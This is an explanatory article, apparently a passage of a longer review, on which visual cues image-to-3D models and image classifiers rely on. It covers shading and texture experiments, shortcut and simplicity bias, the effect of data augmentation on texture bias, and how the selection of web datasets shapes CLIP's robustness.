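Before measuring, the researchers scaled both shapes to fit a sphere of radius 1 and rotated the output to match the true shape as closely as possible, so errors in size or orientation don't count. They multiplied the results by 1,000, so Trellis's error of 39.6 on scanned objects is an average distance of about 4% of the sphere's radius, or 4 mm for an object 20 cm across. When they rendered the scanned objects from three sets of random viewpoints, the average error had a standard deviation of 0.4 for Trellis and 1.6 for SF3D, so differences of a point or two matter little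 for some models.

### Removing shading and texture

In this test, texture means the pattern of reflectance on the surface, roughly its paint. The researchers replaced it with plain grey, a checkerboard, computer-generated noise or a random real material, each with and without lighting. The table shows errors on the toys for four of the models.

| Surface in the picture | SF3D | InstantMesh | Hunyuan3D-2 | Trellis |
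|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texture and shading | 52.8 | 49.8 | 38.7 | 37.8 |
| Random material, shading kept | 53.6 | 50.8 | 39.1 | 37.8 |
| Plain grey, shading kept | 53.6 | 47.5 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Original texture, no shading | 67.9 | 54.4 | 44.8 | 46.9 |
| Checkerboard, no shading | 76.9 | 58.6 | 48.3 | 49.9 |
| Plain grey, no shading | 87.4 | 59.7 | 58.1 | 58.6 |

Replacing texture but keeping shading barely changes the leading models' errors, whereas removing shading raises every model's error. On the scanned objects with grey surfaces, Trellis's error also rises from 41.1 to 72.0 when shading is removed. Li and colleagues conclude that shading matters more than texture.

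However, the models can also use texture. The last row gives their error on a flat grey silhouette, which has no cues inside the outline. Compared with that row, texture alone lowers Trellis's error by 11.7 points, shading alone by 20.1, and both together by 20.8. Texture is therefore a backup cue. As with the invented cow-and-camel network, removing it alone barely raises the error because the other cue is enough.

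Without shading, all four models do worse with a checkerboard than with the original texture. A checkerboard should be a good cue to shape, because its squares look narrower where the surface turns away. But the original texture may help more because its colours mark out parts, such as the windows of a toy car.

"Shading" here includes cast shadows and highlights, because rendering without lighting removes them along with the gradual changes in brightness that the equation describes. The scanned objects also had some real light and shadow recorded in their textures. The researchers removed these with a separate program, and any errors it made would affect the results for those objects.

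### Outlines, edges and perspective

Many image-to-3D models receive a mask that marks which pixels belong to the object. The researchers widened this mask without changing any pixels inside the original outline. The strongest widening used a 60-pixel setting on pictures 512 pixels wide. The researchers also hid part of the object, reduced the picture to its outline and internal edges, blurred those edges, and removed perspective. The errors below are again for toys.

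| Change | CRM | SF3D | InstantMesh | Hunyuan3D-2 | Trellis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 52.8 | 49.8 | 38.7 | 37.8 |
| Mask widened, strongest version | 89.4 | 90.9 | 75.5 | 50.3 | 39.9 |
| Part of object hidden, strongest version | 82.4 | 84.2 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 59.5 |
| Only outline and edges | 75.8 | 78.5 | 62.7 | 44.7 | 50.3 |
| Edges blurred | 63.4 | 57.1 | 49.7 | 38.8 | 38.9 |
| Perspective removed | 60.3 | 60.8 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 39.8 |

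Widening the mask hurts every model in the table, though Trellis loses only 2 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the others may rely too much on the silhouette. Whether they rely on it too much depends on how people use the model. A wide mask marks the extra border as part of the object, and someone who drew the mask by hand would want the model to follow it. A mask made by a program may contain errors, so a model that can detect them from the rest of the picture is more useful.

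Trellis isn't the most robust model in every test. When the researchers shuffled the pixels within each 10 × 10 block in pictures of scanned objects, Trellis's error rose by 21.5 points and Hunyuan3D-2's by 9.7. The shuffle destroys fine detail but preserves the average brightness of each block, so Hunyuan3D-2 seems to handle coarse shading alone better.

Orthographic projection removes perspective by rendering an object so that its far parts don't look smaller than its near ones. This raised the error of every model except CRM, which improved by 1.6 points on toys and 1.8 on scanned objects. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to CRM's training on orthographic pictures. This is the study's clearest link between a model's training images and its reliance on a cue, since a model can't learn to rely on perspective from pictures that have none. But CRM differs from the other models in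 other ways too, so a stronger test would train one model twice on the same objects, once with perspective and once without.

Training data may also affect how models respond to lighting. Li and colleagues replaced the realistic surroundings, which light an object from many sides, with light from a single direction. On scanned objects, this raised InstantMesh's error from 54.5 to 60.6 and Trellis's from 39.6 to 44.0, but Hunyuan3D-2's only from 41.8 to 42.8. The researchers suspect that the models were trained on pictures with different lighting, but didn't test this.

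### Shapes the models have not learned

Recognising the object is not enough for these models to recover its shape accurately. The researchers used style transfer to redo the pictures in six styles, including oil painting and ink drawing, which kept the objects recognisable but changed their shading and texture. Trellis's error on toys rose from 37.8 to between 43.8 and 52.6, depending on the style.

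The models still do much better on familiar shapes. Li and colleagues also tested them on Zeroverse, a set of meaningless shapes assembled at random from simple textured solids. Trellis's error rose from 39.6 on scanned objects to 78.1 on these shapes, and Hunyuan3D-2's rose from 41.8 to 78.1. Error also rose on the visible surface alone, which excludes the hidden back that the models have to guess, even though the pictures contained shading. Trellis's error there rose from 19.8 to 43.2, and Hunyuan3D-2's from 19.1 to 35.5.

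Each type of model failed differently. The one-pass models produced objects with smooth backs, the models that generate extra views produced views that didn't match, and Hunyuan3D-2 and Trellis tended to add symmetry that the real shapes lacked.

The assembled shapes may simply be harder to reconstruct, so the researchers also spliced scanned objects together. Joining half of one object to half of another typically raised the error by more than 10 points. Replacing one corner block, about an eighth of the volume, raised Hunyuan3D-2's error by about 20 points. When each of the eight corner blocks came from a different object, the error rose about as much as it did with the assembled shapes.

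Li and colleagues conclude that these models need a meaningful shape to generalise. But splicing also adds abrupt joins and makes the objects more complicated. Joining halves of two similar mugs would leave a join but still make a recognisable mug, which would help separate the effect of the join from the effect of losing a meaningful shape. "Familiar" may also be a better word than "meaningful", because a model trained on assembled shapes might handle them well even though they mean nothing to people.

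### Adding shading to a line drawing

Li and colleagues then tried to restore missing cues. They turned pictures of scanned objects into line drawings and used the image generator FLUX to add plausible shading and texture.

| Input | InstantMesh | SF3D | Trellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 54.5 | 61.6 | 39.6 |
| Line drawing | 66.1 | 79.5 | 51.3 |
| Line drawing with added shading and texture | 59.4 | 67.4 | 50.0 |

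The additions recovered 58% of InstantMesh's loss and 68% of SF3D's, but only 11% of Trellis's. FLUX had no access to the real object, so it had to infer the shading from the lines and from what it had learned about objects. The improvement may come from that knowledge, or from making the drawings look more like the models' training pictures. Adding shading that makes the object look solid but implies the wrong shape would help separate these explanations. If the error still fell, much of the benefit would come from the resemblance to training pictures.

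### How far the results reach

Unfamiliar pictures also complicate the comparison between shading and texture. A plain grey object with normal shading looks like unpainted plaster, and the models' training data may include many similar renderings. It probably includes few objects with no shading at all, so some of the drop in performance from removing shading may come from the pictures being unfamiliar. Edge pictures raise the same problem. Wu and colleagues' depth network did well on edge pictures, but unlike the models in *Cue3D*, it had been trained on them.

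The scores of the weakest models are also hard to interpret. LGM's error rose only from 83.0 on scanned objects to 86.2 on assembled shapes, but this doesn't show that it copes well with unfamiliar shapes. Its output was already poor, and rotating a poor shape to best fit the true one can hide further damage. Errors can go much higher (OpenLRM's reached 124 on toys with the widest masks), but a small rise from a high starting point is still weak evidence that a model doesn't need a cue.

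Li and colleagues also checked, for each pair of cues, whether changing them harmed the reconstruction of the same objects. The rank correlation was 0.66 between shading and texture and 0.60 between shading and style, but at most 0.34 between the silhouette and any other cue. Shading and texture may support each other on the same objects, or some objects may be harder to reconstruct after any change to their surface.

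All the main tests used clean renderings of single objects. Photographs of real scenes often also contain clutter, reflections and objects that hide one another, and the researchers leave testing on more varied real images to future work.

### Why the results differ from those for object recognition

Jiang and colleagues found that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape to recognise objects, while the leading models in *Cue3D* hardly need texture if they have shading. These results are compatible, partly because "texture" means something different in each study. Blurring a photograph weakens fine surface detail, whether it comes from paint or from small variations in light. For example, the hairs of a cow's coat cast tiny shadows on one another. Blurring would remove these shadows as texture, but a renderer would treat them as shading.

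Reconstructing an object's shape and classifying it also require different information. Painting a toy car with a ladybird's spots doesn't change its shape, so a model that reconstructs the car should ignore the spots. But surface patterns are useful to a classifier because they often distinguish classes with similar shapes, such as cheetahs and lions.

Shading also helps recognition, but cue-conflict images usually leave it out because it is hard to separate from texture in a photograph. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* uses rendered 3D models instead, which lets it keep each object's shading while giving it another object's texture. Adding shading and the shadows on the object itself raised the networks' average shape bias from 56% to 70%, and the share of shapes they recognised from 35% to 45%. People's recognition of the shapes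 rose from 87% to 92%. The networks may have inferred solid shape from the shading, or they may have used it as another familiar surface pattern that occurs with the right shape.

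## Tracing a cue to the training data

A training image usually offers several cues to the right answer, and a network could learn any of them. Which one it learns depends on how reliably each cue indicates the answer in the training data (its predictivity) and how easily the network can extract it (its availability). The network's design and training method also matter, so finding a cue in the training images doesn't prove that those images caused the network to rely on it.

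### How one cue holds back another

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Suppose that a simple model has to tell cows from camels in 1,000 photographs. The label *y* is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The shape feature *s* is +1 for a cow's outline and −1 for a camel's, and the background feature *b* is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Shape matches the label in all 1,000 photographs and background in 950. The output is *z* = *us* + *vb*, where *u* and *v* are the weights that the model has to learn, and the logistic loss for each photograph is

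log(1 + *e*^(−*yz*)).

The learning signal for a weight is how fast the total loss falls as that weight increases. Shape always matches the label, so each photograph adds the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong animal to the signal for *u*. At the start, both weights are 0 and every probability is 50%, so the signal is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 for shape and (950 − 50) × 0.5 = 450 for background.

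Suppose the model fits the background weight first. The best value for *v* on its own is the log-odds of 95%, which is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.

| Photographs | Number | Probability of the wrong animal | Signal for shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background matches the label | 950 | 5% | 47.5 |
| Background doesn't match | 50 | 95% | 47.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 95 |

The signal for shape has fallen from 500 to 95, although shape is still the better cue. Half of the remaining signal comes from only 50 photographs. A large network could memorise those 50 from incidental details, which would remove their share of the signal without the network learning anything about shape. If the background had matched in all 1,000 photographs, the signal for shape would be 50 at the same weight and would keep falling towards zero as *v* grew.

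Shape has a starting signal of 500 and background has 450, so shape should be slightly ahead, and the example doesn't explain why the model would learn the background first. Background gets ahead if it is more available, for example because its feature takes the values +10 and −10 instead of +1 and −1. The signal for its weight is then ten times as large, and each change in the weight has ten times the effect on the output. The background's contribution to the output therefore starts to grow 100 × 450/500 = 90 times as fast as that of shape.

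The example also gives the model a ready-made shape feature. A real network has to build one over many layers, and a weak signal slows that process. In this model, the background outweighs shape only temporarily. With enough training, *u* keeps growing while *v* falls back towards 1.47, so shape eventually decides the output whenever the two disagree. In a real network, training may stop, or the network may memorise the exceptions, long before that happens.

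### Easy cues against reliable ones

Hermann and Lampinen tested which property a network learns when two are equally reliable. They generated 100,000 pictures of single objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and drew training sets of 4,900 in which two properties always went together. Every triangle might be red, for instance, so either property could predict the label. After training on linked shape and colour, a probe could decode colour almost perfectly from AlexNet's features, but shape much less well. In two layers, shape was harder to decode than before training. When shape and texture were linked, shape was easier to decode. ResNet-50 and untrained networks showed the same order, with colour easiest to decode, then shape, then texture.

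CNNs trained on ImageNet usually follow texture when it conflicts with shape, so a network's preference can't be a fixed property of CNNs across all shapes and textures. The comparison is loose, though, because this result comes from conflict images and the other comes from probes. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which uses similar pictures, gives another reason for caution. If factors such as complexity, learning order and position affect how a network represents a property, the difference between two properties' probe scores may not match the difference in how much the output depends on each.

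Hermann and Lampinen also made the easy property less reliable than the hard one. In this experiment, the inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could extract the easy property, while the hard one required an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. A five-layer network still preferred the easy property when it matched the label 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time. When the easy property was a poor guide to the label, the network relied on the hard one, which shows that it could learn the hard property.

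Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found an even stronger preference for easy features. They define a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. Their simplest feature is a number that is negative for one class and positive for the other, so one threshold separates them. In their "5-slab" features, the two classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds.

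In one experiment, networks were trained on examples with one simple feature and 49 complex ones, each of which perfectly predicted the label. The test for reliance was to shuffle a feature's values among the examples, so that the feature no longer carried information about the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect. Yet the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy from the complex features when the simple one was missing from the data.

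In a version with pictures, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. One class always had a zero above a car, and the other a one above a truck. ResNet-50 and three other CNNs used only the digit. The digit was simpler than the vehicle, but it was also more reliable in practice, since GoogLeNet reached only 95.4% accuracy when it had to use the vehicles alone. This weakens the evidence that CNNs rely on a cue because it is simple.

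Another experiment on numerical data rules out that explanation. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature only 95% predictive and kept the complex features, now with seven bands, 100% predictive. The networks scored 94–95% on new examples and fell to chance when the simple feature was scrambled, so they had not used the complex features. Their accuracy on the training examples was 98% to 99.9%, above the 95% possible with the simple feature alone. They had probably memorised most of the examples that the simple feature gets wrong, which would have removed much of the training signal favouring the complex features.

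Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because the field has no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. The effect also seems milder on photographs. A standard ResNet-50 loses some accuracy on them when experimenters suppress any one of shape, texture or colour, so it does not rely on just one of these cues.

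### Varying predictivity and availability separately

In these experiments, "easy" depended on the features the researchers had chosen. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) make availability adjustable. Each of their examples starts from two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. The sign of the core feature matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut matches it between 50% and 90% of the time. The researchers multiply each number by a constant, place it along a random direction in 100 dimensions, and add the two resulting vectors. A larger constant makes a feature more available without making it more predictive.

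The core feature and the shortcut are correlated, so even an ideal classifier would rely partly on the shortcut. The researchers therefore score reliance from −1 (the output always follows the core feature) to +1 (it always follows the shortcut) and subtract the ideal classifier's score from the network's. They call the difference shortcut bias.

When both features were 90% predictive, networks with eight layers favoured the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured this shortcut even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias, while networks without a nonlinear step between layers had very little. How much a network relies on a shortcut can therefore depend on its design as well as its training data.

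The paper also derives a rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer. A nonlinear network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *aμ*, where the constant *a* sets the feature's availability and *μ* measures its predictivity. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to *μ* = 1.28 and one of 80% to *μ* = 0.84, so the network should be more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature is more than 1.28/0.84 = 1.52 times as available as the other. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. The derivation needs several approximations, and the difference between the two features first appears in the ninth derivative of the paper's measure, so the rule predicts the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

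Size is one thing that makes a cue more available in an image. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions and let the colour of each indicate the label. When the two colours were equally predictive, a small ResNet became more biased towards the circle as the circle got larger. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network favoured it even if its colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than objects, which may be one reason networks learn them so readily. Size may also favour texture, since the pattern of an animal's coat fills its whole body, while its outline is only a thin line.

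### Cropping and other alterations

People who train image networks usually crop, recolour or blur the photographs at random, which is called data augmentation. Because the network learns from the altered pictures, augmentation can change how predictive a cue is even when the collection of photographs stays the same.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith first tested whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on ambiguous pictures, once with the shape as the label and once with the texture. On large letters made of small letters, both networks learned shape at least as accurately as texture, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to learn shape. The pictures and architectures were the same, so the labels alone determined which cue the networks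 learned. They concluded that the preference for texture comes mainly from training on ImageNet, and looked for its source there.

Networks are usually trained on ImageNet with random crops. Each time a photograph is used in training, the program cuts out a rectangle covering 8% to 100% of it and resizes it to fixed dimensions. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith compared networks trained this way with networks trained only on the centre of each picture.

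| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Random crops favour texture because they often cut through an object's outline but leave its surface recognisable. Suppose a cow stands in the middle of a square photograph and takes up 60% of its width and height. If the crops are square and every area from 8% to 100% of the photograph is equally likely, only about 47% of them contain the whole cow. The rest lose its full outline and show a back and two legs, or a patch of flank, but most crops that show any part of the cow also show its coat. If every crop covers at least 64% of the photograph, its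 sides are at least 80% as long as the original's, so it always contains the whole cow.

The researchers tried that minimum as one of several changes to ResNet-50's training. Each row of the table adds a change to those above it. "Shape answers" and "texture answers" are shares of all answers on the original cue-conflict images.

| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
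|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + alterations on 75% of pictures, not 50% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

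The largest single step, from 36.1% to 48.7%, came from limiting the crops. Shape answers more than tripled, while the total of shape and texture answers hardly changed (60.1% at the start and 61.6% at the end), so these networks had moved from texture to shape. Shape bias can also rise merely because a network gets worse at recognising texture. Training on edge-filtered pictures raised shape bias to 24.8%, but mostly by lowering texture answers to 38.9%, while shape answers rose only to 12.8%.

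Blur and noise probably work by hiding fine detail in some of the training pictures, which makes texture less predictive. Colour distortion may work because the texture half of a conflict image also carries the colour of its class. These augmentations increased shape bias without training on stylised images, the method that earlier researchers had used. But ImageNet accuracy fell by 5.5 points, so some of the texture that the networks stopped using was evidently useful for telling ImageNet's classes apart.

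### Training objective and architecture

ImageNet's labels might encourage networks to rely on texture. The dataset includes many dog breeds with similar shapes, and a network needs to use their coats to tell them apart. To test this, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on objectives that don't use the labels, such as predicting whether an image had been rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. They then froze the convolutional layers, trained new final layers to classify images, and tested the networks on the conflict images.

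Some of these objectives lowered texture bias compared with ordinary training, and others raised it. The effects were small but statistically significant, and largely independent of the architecture. Networks still classified mostly by texture under every combination of objective and architecture, so learning features from class labels can't be the whole cause. However, the new final layers were trained on labels and may have contributed to the preference. Which cue these layers used mattered because shape could also be decoded from the hidden layers of networks that usually classified by texture.

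Architectures that did better on ImageNet generally had less texture bias. Designs meant to resemble the human visual system did not substantially change the bias, and neither did replacing convolution with self-attention, which lets distant parts of an image exchange information.

These results come from 2019. Two vision transformers of the same design differed much more on the visual anagrams, but they had been trained on different images as well as with different objectives. The images may explain part of that gap, so it doesn't show that the objective matters more than Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found when they kept the photographs the same.

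### Everyday, medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks trained separately on five datasets of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images. They used only random crops and mirror images as augmentation. They tested each network with the same shuffling, smoothing and conversion to grey as in their comparison with people.

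Networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Removing colour did more harm on medical images than on everyday ones. Smoothing did the most harm on satellite images, where removing colour also caused a noticeable loss. These comparisons between kinds of image don't mean that each network used a single cue, and shuffling lowered accuracy in all three groups.

Results also differed within each group, which the averages don't show. Colour could not matter for the chest images, which are all grey. Smoothing caused moderate losses on images of tissue and blood cells but had little effect on images of skin and retinas. The retina network's average accuracy across five classes was only 44%, where guessing gives 20%, so it had little accuracy to lose and its results are weaker evidence of what it relied on.

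The main comparison changes more than the images. For everyday photographs, most of the networks had already trained on ImageNet, whereas the medical and satellite networks started from random weights. Burgert and colleagues checked this in both directions:

- **Everyday networks trained from scratch** depended more on colour and texture than the others had. Light shuffling hurt them more, but heavy shuffling hurt them less in several datasets, especially on flowers.
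- **Medical and satellite networks that started from ImageNet** kept broadly the same pattern. On satellite images, they lost up to 7% more from shape suppression and up to 20% less from texture or colour suppression.

The change on satellite images is useful evidence on its own, because earlier training on everyday photographs moved the networks towards shape while the architecture and the final task stayed the same. But some differences between the three groups remain. The networks trained from scratch made 50 passes through the medical images, 80 through the satellite images and 100 to 300 through the everyday ones.

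The tasks differ as well as the images. Telling two types of blood cell apart may require the colour of the stain, and telling farmland from forest may require the pattern of the ground, whatever else is in the pictures. Shuffling may also remove less information from a picture of fields, which has no central object to break up. The results therefore show that reliance varies with the combination of images and task, but not how much each contributes. To separate the two effects, a researcher could label the same satellite images once by type of land and once by the outline of the largest building, then train a network on each set of labels. This would extend Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's experiment, which labelled the same pictures by shape or by texture.

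### Showing that the data caused it

Suppose that an investigator thinks a network uses grass to identify cows because 95% of the cows in its training set stand on grass. The most direct test is to train the network again with that statistic changed and everything else fixed. The two training sets could look like this:

| | Strong link | No link |
|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 250 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 250 |
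| Camels on grass | 25 | 250 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 250 |

Both training sets have 500 pictures of cows and 500 of camels, and in each set 500 pictures show grass and 500 show sand. The sets differ only in how often each animal appears on each background. The investigator uses the same architecture, augmentation and amount of training for both, then tests the networks on the same pictures. If the link between cows and grass in the first set caused the reliance on grass, the second network, trained without that link, should do much better on cows on sand. Training sets in which 70% or 85% of the cows appear on grass should give results in between. Each condition needs several training runs, because two networks can differ just from their random starting weights.

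Hermann and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on Waterbirds, the pictures of birds pasted onto land or water. The type of bird matched the label in 99% of the pictures in every training set, but the share of matching backgrounds varied. As that share rose, a small ResNet became more accurate on pictures where bird and background agreed and less accurate on those where they disagreed. Both changes were much larger than for a statistically ideal classifier. How often the background matched the label in training therefore affected how much the network relied on it, but the network relied on it more than was justified by how well it predicted the label.

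They then varied the background's availability. The networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, removed squares of the background, made the background grey, filtered out its fine detail or added noise to it. They trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change. Enlarging the bird isolates the background's effect least well, because it also makes the bird more available. The researchers found similar effects when they took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, froze its features and trained only a new final layer. An investigator can therefore test a large model this way with less computation, but the test shows only the effect of the data used to train the final layer.

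More recent work suggests that predictivity and availability are hard to separate once training begins. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how well a shortcut predicted the label and found that its measure of the shortcut's availability rose with predictivity. Hermann and colleagues avoid this problem by setting availability in advance, through a feature's size or clarity. The 2026 paper also found a second shortcut in Waterbirds, which arises because a large majority of the birds are landbirds. The paper's availability measure can miss a shortcut that a network learns after another one. The equal numbers of cows and camels in the table above prevent a shortcut based on class imbalance, but an investigator should still look for others in the retrained network.

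Researchers can also change a property of every training picture, as Shao and colleagues did with frequency bands, instead of changing a link between two things.

Changing only one statistic is harder with real photographs. Cows on sand may stand farther from the camera or in brighter light than cows on grass, so adding more of them changes distance and lighting too. Researchers can match the photographs on those properties, or they can paste the same cows onto both backgrounds, which leaves the same pasting faults in every training set. The experiment should also include a second architecture, since Hermann and colleagues found that linear and nonlinear networks learned different cues from the same data. Most researchers can't afford to repeatedly retrain a model such as CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. They have to test smaller models, where a link between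 grass and cows may have a stronger or weaker effect than in CLIP.

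## Judging what web photographs and first-person video teach a model

Models such as CLIP learn from web photographs whose statistics nobody planned. A picture reaches a web dataset only if someone chose the subject, framed it and posted it, often with a caption, and each of these choices can strengthen the link between an object and its surroundings. Suppose cows spend 60% of their time on grass and the rest in a barn or yard, and people are 12 times as likely to post a picture of a cow when it is on grass. Grass then appears in 0.6 × 12 / (0.6 × 12 + 0.4) = 95% of posted cow pictures. A head-mounted camera would also record cows in the barn, but its video would have its own regularities, because one person sees the same few places repeatedly.

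### How a photograph gets into a dataset

The people who build datasets make a further selection. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, compared six large collections from different sources:

| Collection | Images | Source |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 100 million | Flickr, a photo-sharing website |
| CC | 12 million | Captioned images from across the internet |
| DataComp | 1 billion | Common Crawl, an archive of web pages |
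| LAION | 2 billion | Common Crawl |
| WIT | 11.5 million | Wikipedia |
| ImageNet | 14 million | Search engines |

LAION's makers used CLIP to decide which images to keep, so a picture that CLIP couldn't match to its caption was less likely to be included.

Captions affect the selection too, because people don't always name what they photograph. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. The photo's title named the object's class in only 52% of cases, but the title, description and tags together named it in 94%.

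The researchers also searched the text of about 15 million YFCC pictures for the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. About 1.7 million pictures matched exactly one class. One class had 280,351 of these, or about a sixth, while another had one and 47 had none. Some classes are probably missing because the search discarded any picture whose text matched two classes. "Sea lion", one of the missing classes, contains "lion". Even so, training on these pictures would expose a model to some objects against thousands of backgrounds and others against very few.

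### Telling collections apart

If large web collections all sampled the visual world evenly, nobody could tell which one a picture came from. Liu and He tested this by training a network to identify the source. They trained it on a million pictures from each of three collections and tested it on 10,000 new ones from each. For YFCC, CC and DataComp, it was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When they split one collection at random into several "datasets", the network could only memorise which dataset each picture belonged to, and this became impractical as the number of pictures grew.

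Across all 20 ways of choosing three collections from the six, a network's accuracy at identifying which collection a picture came from ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. It was above 80% in 16 cases. The other four were the ones that included both DataComp and LAION, the two collections drawn from Common Crawl. Their scores, 62.8% to 72.1%, are close to the 66.7% that a network would get by always recognising the third collection and guessing between these two. The source of the pictures therefore seems to explain much of what makes a collection recognisable.

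In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) looked for the properties that distinguish images in YFCC, CC and DataComp. They reduced every image to one kind of information, then trained a new network to predict which dataset it came from.

| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2% |
| Object outlines | 73.2% |
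| Estimated depth | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only, in grey | 70.4% |
| A map of which class each pixel belongs to | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The average colour | 48.5% |

The collections differ in almost every property the researchers tested. YFCC's pictures are darker than the others and more often show outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp has many digital graphics. Differences in file compression could also have revealed which collection a picture came from. To reduce these differences, the researchers passed each picture through a network that compresses and rebuilds it, but accuracy at identifying the collection fell only to 77.4%.

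As with probe scores, a high percentage doesn't show that the network trained on whole pictures used that information. The percentages also overlap in what they measure. A network can recognise a car or a person from an outline, so if one collection has more cars, outlines alone will help to identify it. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless treat outlines and depth as evidence of differences in geometry rather than in subject matter.

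Testing whether a model can name an image's source collection also can't detect a bias that all the collections share. If 95% of the cows in each collection stand on grass, the grass doesn't help the model tell the collections apart. And a difference between collections doesn't show that any of them contains a shortcut. The darkness of YFCC's images would mislead an object classifier only if some classes were darker than others.

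Researchers have since used the same test on driving scenes, licence plates and brain scans, according to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), which re-examines it for web images.

### Why CLIP copes with sketches and odd viewpoints

CLIP recognises objects in sketches and from unusual angles much better than models trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy under suppression is close to people's, though unusual backgrounds still mislead it. CLIP differs from ImageNet models in its images, its captions and its training method, and researchers have tried to find out which of these is responsible.

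A model that is better on ordinary photographs is usually better on sketches too, so Fang and colleagues needed a measure that allows for this. They used effective robustness, which is

*ρ* = (accuracy on the harder test) − *β*(accuracy on ImageNet),

where *β* gives the score on the harder test that one would expect from an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test, ImageNet models usually lose 12 points and CLIP loses 6. If both started from 75%, CLIP's effective robustness would be 69 − 63 = 6 points.

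To test the effect of captions, the researchers trained networks on the same ImageNet photographs with either the recovered Flickr text or class labels. The caption-trained network was less accurate on ImageNet than the label-trained one (31.5% against 48.7%), so it is fairer to compare it with networks trained on fewer labeled pictures. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, and ObjectNet contains household objects photographed at random angles against random backgrounds.

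| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the pictures | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Captions, all the pictures | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 40% of the pictures | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that training with captions doesn't make a model more robust when the images stay the same. The results support this for renditions and sketches, where the caption-trained network did no better than expected from its ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet it did about two points better, so captions may help slightly with odd viewpoints. But none of these networks was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP, so captions can't explain most of CLIP's robustness.

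In a second experiment, the researchers used YFCC pictures and removed nearly all the language from training. They trained a network to match altered versions of the same picture, then to classify the 1.7 million pictures that their text search had labelled. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the harder tests. A CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the harder tests. Changing the test captions and the training method also made little difference, and earlier studies had found that the number of pictures doesn't affect effective robustness when the pictures come from the same distribution. That leaves the choice of pictures as the main cause. Captions still influence that choice, since the YFCC subset includes only pictures with an English title or description.

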